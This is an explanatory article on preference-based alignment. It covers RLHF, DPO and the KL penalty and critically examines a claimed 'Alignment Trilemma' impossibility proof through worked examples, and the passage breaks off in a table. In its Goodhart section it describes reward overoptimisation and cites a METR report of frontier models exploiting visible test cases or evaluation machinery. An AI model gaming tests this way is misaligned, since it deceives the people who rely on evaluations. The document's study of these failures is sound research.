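# Trade-offs among optimisation strength, value coverage and generalisation in preference-based alignment

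## How preference-based alignment works and what the trade-off claim says

Preference-based alignment trains an AI model, usually a language model, towards an objective learned from judgements of its outputs. People, or another model used in their place, compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a numerical score, and further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers need such a method because a pre-trained language model has only learned to continue text, and nobody can write "helpful, honest and harmless" as a formula to train on.

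The score is an imperfect proxy for what people want, and many researchers suspect that training hard on it therefore has drawbacks. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) stated a sweeping version of this suspicion as a theorem, which says that no feedback-based method can guarantee arbitrarily strong optimisation, perfect capture of human values and reliable generalisation to new situations all at once. Gaikwad calls this the Alignment Trilemma.

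Sources disagree about whether the trilemma has been proven. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of the theory of language models, report it as mathematically proven. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, treat a trilemma of the same name as a checklist and allow that one method may improve all three items. Gaikwad's own paper disclaims a "definitive impossibility theorem" in the abstract but promises a proof in the introduction. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "strong", "values", "generalisation" and "impossible" each have several meanings in this literature, and a trade-off that holds under one meaning can fail under another.

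### From comparisons to a proxy reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual recipe, which has three phases. First, developers fine-tune the pre-trained model on examples of good answers. The result serves as the reference policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs). Second, they have this model produce pairs of answers to many prompts, collect a choice between the answers in each pair, and fit a reward model to the choices. Third, they train the language model to earn a high reward.

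Why comparisons, and not grades? Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, gives the practical reason: a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, and still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate or safer. But a pile of choices is not yet a quantity that training can maximise. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one. It assumes that every output $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

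$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

When two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the output with the higher reward wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2 it wins 88%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters until the gaps it assigns make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which is logistic regression on reward differences. The fitted score is the proxy reward. True value is how good an output actually is by the standard that the proxy stands for, and usually nobody observes it.

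Predicted choices depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding a constant to all the rewards for a given prompt doesn't change them. The proxy therefore has no meaningful zero, and the winner of a comparison may still be a bad answer. A choice also doesn't show why the rater made it. In Zhao's example, which concerns a medical question, the rater picks a cautious answer over a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. The label records only which answer won, so the reward model has to infer from other comparisons how much the rater values caution relative to brevity and how the same rater would judge two longer answers.

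Disagreement in raters' choices is also ambiguous. If 73% of choices favour one answer, everyone may mildly prefer it and sometimes waver, or 73% of people may firmly prefer it while 27% firmly prefer the other. A single Bradley-Terry reward fits both cases, with the same gap of 1 between the two answers' rewards.

Replacing human judges with an AI judge does not change the mathematics, but it changes what the score approximates. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that training then targets another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

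### Optimisation with a KL penalty

If the last phase simply maximised the proxy reward, the language model could drift towards strange outputs that no rater saw but that the reward model scores highly. Developers therefore add a penalty proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new output distribution has moved from the reference policy's. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, averaged over the outputs that the new model produces, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the model within the range where the reward model is accurate and to keep its outputs varied.

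The training objective, to be maximised, is then

$$\text{average proxy reward} \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. A larger β makes drift cheaper, so β measures how hard training pushes on the proxy. This is Gaikwad's convention. Rafailov and colleagues, Zhao and many others write β for the penalty's coefficient itself, so their β goes *down* as the pressure goes up, which is a reliable source of confusion when one reads these papers side by side.

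The objective has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, require the probabilities to sum to 1 and set the derivative with respect to each of them to zero. Out comes the condition that the logarithm of new probability over old equals β times the reward, plus a constant that is the same for every output. Hence

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

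In words: multiply each output's reference probability by exp(β × reward), then divide by the total $Z_\beta(x)$ so that the results sum to 1.

Take a prompt with just two possible outputs. The reference policy gives output A with probability 0.8 and output B with probability 0.2, and the proxy rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. At β = 1, A keeps its weight of 0.8 while B's becomes 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544. The total is 1.344, so B's new probability is 0.544 / 1.344, or about 0.40. Other values of β work the same way:

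| β | Probability of B | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |

The optimum always depends on the reference policy. If B's reference probability had been one in a million, the same reward gap would need a β of nearly 14 to make the two outputs equally likely, and an output with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero however large its reward. In practice, developers approximate the optimum instead of enumerating every possible output. They use a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which samples outputs, scores them and adjusts the model in small steps.

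Two other methods optimise for preferences without that loop. Best-of-n does no further training. It draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In the two-output example it returns B unless all n draws are A, so B's probability is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. At n = 8 this is 0.83, about what the exponential formula gives at β = 3. With more than two outputs the match is rough, because best-of-n uses only the proxy's ranking while the exponential formula also uses the sizes of the gaps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, inverts the exponential formula. If a model is the optimum for some reward, that reward must equal 1/β times the logarithm of the model's probability over the reference probability, plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels in any comparison between two answers to the same prompt. DPO can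 therefore insert the model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the language model directly to the recorded choices, with no separate reward model. Each update raises the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one, relative to the odds in the reference policy. DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF but, as Zhao notes, it learns only from the comparisons already collected unless somebody gathers new ones.

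### What "strength", "values" and "generalisation" can mean

Researchers measure optimisation strength by β, KL divergence, n, or the number of training steps, and these are not interchangeable. In the table above, going from β = 3 to β = 10 more than triples β but adds only 0.68 to the KL divergence, which cannot exceed 1.61 in that example because B's probability cannot exceed 1. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so β values are hard to compare across reward models. The exponential formula describes where training would end up, so a run that stops early has a large nominal β but a small actual drift. Anyone who claims that "more optimisation" harms something therefore needs to state which of these measures was increased.

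Value coverage is how much of what people value the objective or the trained model reflects. Coverage can be a problem even for a single person, who wants an answer to be true, kind, brief and safe at once. Wang and colleagues describe a reward model as lossy compression of such criteria into one number. In their example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument get the same score, so training does not favour the proof. Coverage is also a problem when many people want different things. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, address this second version with a rival "Alignment Trilemma", which sets the representation of diverse human values against robustness and against tractable demands on samples and compute. Despite the shared name, optimisation strength is not one of its three corners.

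The objective and the trained model can also differ in coverage. Suppose two answers express different, widely held views, the reference policy assigns them equal probability, and their proxy rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. The reward covers both views almost equally, but at β = 50 the exponential formula gives the first answer 99.3% of the probability.

Data coverage is how well the comparisons represent the outputs that the *optimised* model will produce, and it is separate from value coverage. A company could recruit raters from every country but show them only two-paragraph answers. Its comparisons would then reflect many people's values but contain no information about ten-page answers, which strong optimisation might well produce.

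Finally, generalisation can refer to the reward model or the trained model. Zhao defines the reward model's generalisation gap as the difference between how well it predicts preferences on the outputs that supplied the comparisons and how well it predicts them on the optimised model's outputs. Training changes the second set of outputs, so the reward model has to score new outputs even if the prompts never change. The trained model's generalisation is whether its good behaviour persists with new prompts, users and situations. Either kind can fail without the other. After RLHF or DPO, the deployed model answers without using a reward model, so it may behave well on a prompt that the reward model would have scored badly, and an excellent reward model doesn't help on kinds of prompt that training never included. Best-of-n is the exception because it uses the reward model on every request. Gaikwad's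 third corner, reliable generalisation under distribution shift, concerns the trained model, since the formal part of the paper measures the gap between proxy and true value on deployment prompts drawn from a different distribution.

### Goodhart's law

The general suspicion about proxies is much older than language models. Its usual name is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in statistics tends to break down once somebody leans on it "for control purposes", as *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

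- Regressional: proxy and goal correlate imperfectly, so picking the highest proxy scores also picks whatever made the proxy err upwards, as when a coach drafts basketball players on height alone.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range, and optimisation leads outside that range to where the relation is different.
- Causal: proxy and goal go together without the one producing the other, so raising the proxy leaves the goal where it was.
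- Adversarial: some agent games the proxy on purpose.

Answer length illustrates the causal kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and optimisation produces longer answers that are no better. The paper set aside the adversarial kind on the grounds that its models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger models. That warning matters more now that stronger models exist. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on frontier systems that exploited visible test cases or the evaluation machinery instead of doing the intended task, though they add that such cases do not show how common the behaviour is.

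El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where optimising the proxy further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. Researchers call the harmful range, in which the proxy reward still rises but true value falls, overoptimisation. Ulurmak and Kurban rightly insist that each of the four mechanisms needs its own evidence and cannot be inferred from the fall in true value alone.

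### Three readings of "fundamental"

When someone calls a trade-off between strength, value coverage and generalisation fundamental, they might mean any of three things.

They might mean an *impossibility*: no method given the same information can have all three. Gan and colleagues interpret Gaikwad's theorem this way. Only a proof can establish an impossibility, because the claim covers every algorithm, including those nobody has invented.

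They might mean a *frontier*, the set of best combinations achievable with today's data, compute and methods. On a frontier, getting more of one good means accepting less of another, but the frontier itself can move. Despite its language of impossibility, *Position* comes close to this reading in its practical advice. It says that ten or a hundred times more data or compute will not bring proportional gains in fairness and robustness, and that researchers should look for new algorithms instead. This advice makes sense only if a new algorithm could shift the limit. Gaikwad similarly remarks that each existing method moves the curve but none eliminates it.

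A trade-off claim might also describe a *slope*, meaning that when one setting of one method was turned up, something else got worse. Most experiments show this kind of trade-off.

An observed trade-off does not imply an impossibility, as a toy case shows. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a short one with true value 0, a full one with true value 2, and a padded one, the longest, with true value 1. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for an average true value of 0.7. Raters compare every pair equally often, a great many times, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model is then fitted using only length, measured in equal steps from short to full to padded. The best fit adds about 0.43 per step, because the short answer loses so often, so the padded answer gets the highest score. As optimisation strength β increases, average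 true value rises from 0.7 to a peak of 1.2 near β = 4, then falls back towards 1 as the padded answer becomes dominant. More comparisons of the same kind would not remove this systematic error in the proxy, which the literature calls misspecification. Yet a plot of the curve would show a clean trade-off between optimisation strength and true value.

This trade-off, however, comes from the reward model rather than the problem itself. If the reward model gives each answer its own score and is fitted to the same comparisons, the differences between its scores match the differences between the true values. True value then keeps rising as β increases, approaching the maximum of 2.

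The example becomes an impossibility result if we remove every comparison that involves the padded answer and allow its true value to be either 5 or −5. The remaining data are identical in both cases, so any method must give the padded answer the same probability q in both. If the answer is worth 5, the method falls short of the best possible result by at least 3(1 − q); if it is worth −5, by at least 7q. No choice of q brings both shortfalls below 2.1. Changing the loss function or β cannot solve this problem, but collecting a few comparisons with the padded answer would help.

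## The three-way impossibility theorem and its proof

Gaikwad stated the Alignment Trilemma as an impossibility, so it needs a proof that covers every feedback-based method. The first version of *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, from September 2025, offers one in four steps: a definition of the gap between proxy and true value, an identity from calculus, a lower bound on the gap, and a short argument by contradiction. The identity is correct and useful, but the lower bound holds only for weak optimisation, and the contradiction doesn't follow from it. Later versions replace the trilemma with a different theorem, which also has problems.

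### The gap and the three conditions

Write $r$ for the proxy reward of an output and $U$ for its true value. Gaikwad defines the gap of a model π as the average proxy reward of its outputs minus their average true value:

$$\Delta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$$

If a model's answers earn 0.9 from the reward model on average and are really worth 0.6, the gap is 0.3. The trilemma then states that no method can guarantee all of the following:

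- Strong optimisation: β grows without limit.
- Perfect value capture: the gap on the training prompts goes to zero.
- Robust generalisation: the gap stays bounded on every distribution of prompts that the model might meet in deployment.

The proof rests on what Gaikwad calls the instability bound:

$$\Delta(\pi_\beta) \;\ge\; c_1\,\beta\,\varepsilon \;-\; \frac{c_2\,\sigma}{\sqrt{m}} \;-\; c_3\,\mathrm{disc}(S,T)$$

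ε is the amount of misspecification, σ the noise in the raters' labels, m the number of labels, and disc(S,T) the distance between the training prompts S and the deployment prompts T. The c's are positive constants. If ε is above zero, the formula seems to force the gap to grow in proportion to β, so the gap would grow without limit as β does. A second result, the asymptotic theorem, reaches the same conclusion directly from an assumption about what happens at large β.

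Any claim about unlimited β has to go through one of these two results, so the proof stands or falls with them.

### The covariance identity

Both results come from one fact about the exponential formula for the optimised model. Take any property $f$ of an output, such as its length, its true value, or whether it contains an apology. Under the optimised model its average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[f] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[f\,e^{\beta r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{\beta r}]}$$

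where the averages on the right run over the reference policy's outputs. Differentiate with respect to β by the quotient rule. Each derivative of $e^{\beta r}$ brings down a factor of $r$, and the result is

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[f r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[f]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(f, r)$$

When β increases slightly, the average of any property of the outputs changes at a rate equal to that property's covariance with the proxy, measured over the model's current outputs. For example, average answer length increases while longer answers tend to score higher, and stops changing once length and score are uncorrelated.

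The two-output example from the previous section provides a quick check. Output A has proxy reward 0, output B has proxy reward 1, and the reference policy gives B a probability of 0.2. Let $f$ be 1 for B and 0 for A, so that the covariance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is B's current probability. The covariance is 0.16 at β = 0, 0.24 at β = 1, 0.14 at β = 3, and 0.0002 at β = 10. B's probability rises quickly at first and then hardly at all, because little probability remains on A to shift to B.

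*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a version for finite steps. The change in the average of $f$ from the reference policy to the optimised model equals the covariance of $f$ with $e^{\beta r}$ under the *reference* policy, divided by the normalising total $Z_\beta$. In the two-output example at β = 1, the covariance is 0.275 and $Z_\beta$ is 1.344, which gives a change of 0.205 and matches the rise in B's probability from 0.20 to about 0.405. One can estimate this change from the reference policy's samples without training anything, at least while β is small enough that rare outputs don't dominate the average.

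Now put the gap in place of $f$:

$$\frac{d\Delta}{d\beta} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(r - U,\, r) = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\beta}(r) - \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(U, r)$$

The gap grows whenever the covariance of true value with the proxy is smaller than the proxy's variance, which means that one extra point of proxy reward predicts less than one extra point of true value. This is a very weak condition that any noisy proxy is likely to meet. True value itself falls only when its covariance with the proxy is negative, a much more demanding condition discussed in the next section. Gaikwad's quantity doesn't separate the two cases, because the gap also grows when a model's outputs are improving, but more slowly than their scores.

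### From small β to unlimited β

To get from this identity to a gap that grows in proportion to β, Gaikwad assumes that the covariance of $r - U$ with the proxy is at least ε times the proxy's variance for every β from zero up to some limit β₀. Adding up the changes over that range gives the lower bound. But Gaikwad uses the proxy's variance under the reference policy, whereas the identity uses the variance at each β. In the two-output example, the variance at β = 10 is about a thousandth of its value under the reference policy.

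The main text states the bound more carefully than the appendix does, restricting it to small β and subtracting a further term proportional to β². Ignoring noise and shift, suppose the growing part is 0.08β and the subtracted part is 0.02β². The guaranteed gap then peaks at 0.08 when β = 2 and returns to zero at β = 4. At β = 10 the formula guarantees only that the gap exceeds −1.2, which is uninformative if the gap can't go below −1. Past its peak, a bound of this shape gets weaker as optimisation gets stronger, yet the proof of the trilemma drops the β² term and lets β go to infinity.

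The gap also has an upper limit when scores are bounded. If proxy reward and true value both lie between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed 1, whatever β is, and a different scale only changes the limit. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible outputs to a prompt, so any scores for them are bounded. Gaikwad's eighteen "laws of alignment" include the claim that the gap goes to infinity for *any* proxy that differs from true value. This is false for every proxy when scores are bounded.

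The asymptotic theorem avoids the small-β problem by assuming what it needs. It requires the covariance between $r - U$ and the proxy to stay above some fixed positive number however large β becomes. Given that, the gap really does grow without limit, because the changes add up forever. The trouble is that no bounded proxy paired with a bounded true value can meet the requirement:

1. By the identity with $f = r$, the average proxy reward rises at a rate equal to the proxy's variance.
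2. The average proxy reward starts at 0 or above and can't pass 1, so the variance, added up over all β from zero to infinity, comes to at most 1.
3. If the variance stayed above some fixed positive number from some point on, that total would be infinite. Hence one can always find larger and larger values of β at which the variance is as close to zero as one likes.
4. A covariance is never larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of $r - U$ is at most 1, and the proxy's goes to zero along those values of β, so the covariance goes to zero too.

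The asymptotic theorem is therefore logically valid but empty for these systems. The KL divergence leads to the same conclusion. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that, for a bounded score, the KL divergence from the reference policy rises at a rate of β times the score's variance as β increases. In the two-output example the divergence can't exceed 1.61, so β times the variance must have a finite total, which requires the variance itself to shrink even faster.

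One could avoid this problem by allowing infinitely many outputs and scores without an upper limit. The optimiser might then always find a higher-scoring output. It is debatable whether this is a reasonable idealisation of a language model, and Gaikwad would need to argue that it is. The trilemma would then be a theorem about proxies with unlimited scores.

### A misspecified proxy that does no harm

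Suppose the true value $U$ of every output is exactly half its proxy reward $r$. Then $r - U$ is also half of $r$, and its covariance with $r$ is half the variance of $r$. This gives ε = 1/2, so the proxy is badly misspecified by Gaikwad's criterion. But the proxy ranks all outputs exactly as true value does, so optimising it harder can only help.

In the two-output example, A then has true value 0 and B has true value 0.5. The gap and the average true value both rise from 0.10 under the reference policy to 0.50 under strong optimisation, and 0.50 is the highest average true value possible. The two match because half the reward is error and half is true value. The gap initially rises by 0.08 per unit of β, and a straight line with that slope stays below the actual gap until β is a little under 5, where the linear bound fails. At β = 10 the line has reached 0.90, while the gap is 0.50.

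A small change to this example contradicts the trilemma as Gaikwad states it. The proxy rewards stay at 0 and 1, but the true values are now 0.5 for A and 1 for B. One point of proxy reward is still worth half a point of true value, so ε is still 1/2.

| β | Probability of B | Gap if true values are 0 and 0.5 | Gap if true values are 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
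| 3 | 0.83 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.50 | −0.0001 |

The gap in the last column is negative and increases towards zero as β grows, as the covariance identity implies. Strong optimisation holds because β can be as large as we like, and perfect value capture holds because the gap vanishes. Robust generalisation holds because scores lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the gap between −1 and 1 on any prompts. A misspecified proxy can therefore satisfy all three conditions at once.

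Whatever the reward values, adding a constant to all the proxy rewards for a prompt changes Gaikwad's gap but not the predicted choices or the optimised model. The gap's level is therefore arbitrary for a reward model fitted to comparisons, and a gap that goes to zero cannot show that the proxy has captured anyone's values. Even a model that produces only worthless answers has a gap of zero if the proxy correctly scores them at 0.

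The natural fix is to measure *shortfall* instead, which is the true value of the best possible policy minus the true value of the trained one. Shortfall doesn't change when the proxy is rescaled or shifted. It falls to zero in both columns above. It rises again at large β and approaches 1 in the previous section's padded-answer example, where the proxy ranks the wrong output first. Later versions of Gaikwad's paper use shortfall. But with that definition, misspecification alone no longer implies failure under strong optimisation, and the simple three-way conflict disappears.

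### The role of generalisation in the proof

Gaikwad's proof by contradiction splits into two cases, and neither really depends on robust generalisation. A trilemma should need all three of its conditions, because if two of them already conflict, the third is redundant and the result is a dilemma.

For positive ε, Gaikwad argues that unlimited β makes the gap infinite, which contradicts perfect value capture. The argument doesn't use generalisation and needs little else, because a positive ε already amounts to assuming that the proxy fails to capture values. Concluding that values weren't perfectly captured therefore shows little about optimisation.

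In the case where ε is zero, Gaikwad first replies that human values are plural and inconsistent, so that ε cannot be zero everywhere. That may well be true, but it is a claim about people and about how one aggregates their preferences, and the proof offers no argument for it. (The separate trilemma in *Position* rests on a different argument, and the objections here don't touch it.) Gaikwad then adds that even a perfect proxy on the training prompts would fail elsewhere, because the instability bound gives

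$$\Delta_T \ge -c_3\,\mathrm{disc}(S,T)$$

and the distance between training and deployment prompts can be arbitrarily large. But look at the sign. This says that the gap is at least some large negative number. A gap of zero satisfies it comfortably. To show that generalisation fails, Gaikwad would need a lower bound that goes *up* as the deployment prompts move away, and this one goes down.

The rater-noise term has the same defect. It also has a minus sign, so noisier or fewer labels *reduce* the gap that the bound guarantees. Yet according to one of the eighteen laws, the gap goes to infinity if β grows faster than the square root of the number of labels. Noise could cause failures like that, and distribution shift does cause failures in practice, but the bound isn't evidence for either.

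The name "three-way impossibility" suggests that any two of strong optimisation, capture and generalisation can be achieved without the third, but the proof constructs no methods that do this. When scores are bounded, Gaikwad's version of generalisation holds automatically, so strong optimisation always comes with it. If we read ε > 0 as ruling out perfect capture, then no pair that includes capture is achievable, regardless of optimisation.

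### The experiments

Gaikwad also ran small experiments, at a stated cost of under $250, to compare five alignment methods. The experiments plotted the gap against optimisation strength and fitted a straight line for each method. A separate table uses ticks to show which of the trilemma's conditions each method meets.

Even taken at face value, these results couldn't establish the theorem. Even the harmless half-scale proxy produces a positive slope, and the intercept depends on the arbitrary constant in the proxy reward. A straight line fitted over a limited range of β doesn't show whether growth is unlimited or levels off. The ticks would require showing that a gap stays bounded on *every* distribution of prompts, or that a method works at unlimited β, and no finite experiment can show either.

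The appendix reports several changes that reduced the slope or the deployment gap. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training on preferences that considered the written reasoning cut the slope by about 15%. Tightening the KL penalty cut the slope by 18% and lowered proxy scores by 10%. Adding paraphrased prompts to the training data reduced the deployment gap by about 20%, and pooling the judgements of five raters halved the gap's variance on questions about safety. These directions are plausible, but the figures are only illustrations. Readers can't check them because the appendix doesn't name the models, give the number of runs, or explain how Gaikwad measured true value. The whole gap depends on that measure, and if it was another model's score, for instance, the gap would be a difference between two proxies.

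The KL result also has a simpler explanation than an unavoidable tax. A tighter penalty means less optimisation, so the proxy score rises less. We would need to know whether true value rose or fell at the same time, and the two percentages don't show that.

### The replacement theorem about biased feedback

Later versions of the paper drop the three-way claim and study how much feedback a learner needs when raters are systematically wrong about some prompts. This question is more promising because a proof can cover every possible learner, as the example at the end of the previous section did.

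The set-up has two possible worlds. On most prompts, two candidate answers are equally good and the raters choose between them at random, with equal probability. On a small share α of prompts, which Gaikwad calls hard, one answer is better, with a true value of 1/2 + γ against 1/2 − γ for the other. The worlds differ only in which answer is better on the hard prompts. The raters are biased towards the worse answer on these prompts and choose the better one with probability 1/2 − ε. (This ε measures the raters' bias and is different from the ε in the instability bound.) A learner sees the results of n queries and must pick a policy. If the results look nearly alike in both worlds, any learner will sometimes pick the wrong answer.

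An example with ε = 0.1 shows how alike the two worlds look. The first answer wins 40% of comparisons on hard prompts in one world and 60% in the other. The KL divergence between them is 0.2 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.081 per comparison. If one in a hundred prompts is hard, an average query contributes a hundredth of that, or about 0.00081. The guaranteed loss is a constant times $e^{-0.00081\,n}$, so it shrinks by a factor of e about every 1,230 queries. After 10,000 queries, it is 0.03% of its initial value.

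That sample requirement is finite and not especially daunting. Yet the abstract describes it as a need for "exponentially many samples", with the number of samples n inside the exponent. This is backwards, because the loss in the bound shrinks exponentially as n grows, and the number of samples needed scales with 1/(αε²). Gaikwad acknowledges this scaling in the appendix's discussion of tightness, but it fits poorly with the slogan that "the gap always wins".

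One of the later versions gives a lower bound of γ/5 on the loss when queries are few, for any α up to 1/4, but the bound fails when α is small. Choosing the wrong answer on every hard prompt produces a total loss of only 2αγ. At α = 0.01 that is 0.02γ, a tenth of the claimed minimum. The proof works only if hard prompts make up more than a fifth of all prompts, so they are not the rare edge case that the paper describes.

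#### Whether the labels differ between the worlds

The comparison labels in the theorem's two worlds, as Gaikwad defines them, do differ, and in both worlds they favour the worse answer. A learner who knows that raters are biased on hard prompts can reverse their choices and, after enough queries, identify the better answer. With the same data, a learner who trusts the labels becomes ever more confident in the worse one. A bound on the number of queries can't express this difference, because it comes from knowledge of the bias.

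Gaikwad then shows that a "calibration oracle", which identifies the hard prompts and reveals nothing else, closes the gap. The proposed algorithm queries those prompts repeatedly and picks whichever answer does better on average. With comparisons as defined, this picks the wrong answer in both worlds, and more queries make this error more likely. The proof assumes that the measured difference has the correct sign. This fits the paper's other kind of feedback, numerical ratings, which shrink the true difference without reversing it, provided γ is larger than ε.

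However, ratings that favour the better answer on average undermine the lower bound. With γ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, the average rating of the first answer is 0.65 in one world and 0.35 in the other. Each rating on a hard prompt then contributes at least 0.19 of KL divergence, more than twice the 0.08 that Gaikwad's lemma permits. A learner could use these ratings to beat the supposed minimum.

A corrected oracle result would be more modest, because there was no exponential barrier for the oracle to remove. If the learner knows both which prompts are hard and that comparisons there run backwards, it can direct all its queries to those prompts, where they are informative. When α is 0.01, the factor of e then takes about 12 queries instead of 1,230, a hundredfold reduction that would matter a great deal in practice.

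If raters instead choose the more flattering answer on hard prompts 60% of the time, whether or not it is better, comparisons look identical in both worlds. Collecting more of them doesn't help, and any learner must lose at least αγ on average in at least one world. This is an impossibility result for learners that have only these comparisons. The bound with the shrinking exponential doesn't describe this case, because the loss never shrinks. The oracle doesn't help either, because it identifies where the raters are unreliable but not which answer is better. For those prompts, the learner needs a source of judgement with errors that don't follow the flattery, such as an expert's check or the observed result of taking the advice.

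The impossibility returns exactly when the feedback lacks the relevant information. The loss is present for every β, even in an unoptimised model, so optimisation strength does not cause it.

#### Three objectives in conflict

The later versions also contain an inequality about several objectives, and one version reuses the name "Alignment Trilemma" for a conflict between helpfulness, harmlessness and faithfulness. Suppose that on 10% of prompts each of three objectives has a different best answer, and that any other answer gives that objective a loss of at least 0.3. On those prompts, any answer the model gives is not the best one for at least two objectives. Averaged over all prompts, the three losses therefore add up to at least 2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06, so at least one objective has an average loss of 0.02 or more.

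This argument is sound, and it would hold even for a model with perfect information about everyone's values. It concerns disagreement between goals and does not involve learning, distribution shift or β. It also doesn't establish how often such conflicts arise, which is what one would need to know. The inequality and the original trilemma both involve three things, but nothing else connects them.

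### The comparison with the CAP theorem

Gaikwad modelled the trilemma on the CAP theorem, a result in computer science. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002 that no data store spread over several machines can guarantee all three of consistency (every read returns the latest write), availability (every request gets an answer), and partition tolerance (the system still meets its guarantees even if the network loses messages between machines).

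Suppose the connection between two machines fails, and a client writes a new value to one and then requests that value from the other. The second machine has received no information about the write, so it can only return the old value, which breaks consistency, or give no answer, which breaks availability. Any two of the three properties can be achieved together. A system that refuses requests during a network failure stays consistent, one that returns stale data stays available, and if messages always arrive, a system can be both consistent and available.

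In the CAP proof, the missing information is explicit and the contradiction requires all three guarantees. Gaikwad's trilemma has a similar form but lacks both features. The closest parallel in Gaikwad's work is the altered two-world example, in which raters favour flattery in both worlds and the learner is in the position of the cut-off machine. That example gives an impossibility, but it involves only one condition, adequate feedback, and no three-way choice.

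Ulurmak and Kurban make a similar distinction. They keep the CAP theorem as historical inspiration for a three-part vocabulary, disclaim any mathematical equivalence, and define the three terms so that researchers can test them. Optimisation is effective if a method measurably improves its stated proxy. Value fidelity requires evidence that the proxy represents its target for the relevant people and context. Generalisation requires that improvements persist under shifts, attacks and deployment conditions specified in advance. These definitions do not rule out a method that meets all three, and none requires infinite β or a guarantee for every conceivable prompt.

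They treat the instability bound with the same caution. They replace the inequality with a list of factors that may affect the shortfall: optimisation pressure, misspecification, noise, the amount of evidence, distribution shift, and the details of the model and training process. They claim no lower bound and no fixed direction for any of these. Stronger optimisation, for example, may amplify the proxy's errors or improve the target, so its effect has to be measured. This version has none of the original theorem's apparent force, but I think one can fairly reply that the original never had that force either.

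The measurement Ulurmak and Kurban ask for is difficult. A study has to vary the optimisation while holding the base model, the data and the evaluation fixed, and it has to score true value with something other than the proxy. If the same judge or test items supply both scores, shared errors can make the scores agree even when the proxy and true value diverge. Ulurmak and Kurban would count it as evidence against overoptimisation if stronger optimisation improved both the learned objective and the independently measured target, across repeated runs and across shifts chosen beforehand. Their own audit of ten models did not vary training, so they present it as an illustration of the checklist rather than a test of it.

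## When pushing harder on a proxy lowers true value: the theorems

By the covariance identity, average true value rises with β while true value and proxy reward have positive covariance across the model's current outputs, and falls when that covariance is negative. This condition is exact for a model that follows the exponential formula.

Developers can check a reward model on the reference policy's outputs, but this gives only the slope of the curve at β = 0. Optimisation changes the outputs, and the covariance changes with them. The theorems in this section differ mainly in what they assume about that change.

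### A proxy that starts with a correlation of 0.88

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, an economics paper on whether to build preferences into training or apply them afterwards, gives a small example in which the covariance changes sign. A prompt has three possible outputs, here called good, fair and bad:

| Output | Reference probability | True value | Proxy reward |
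|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

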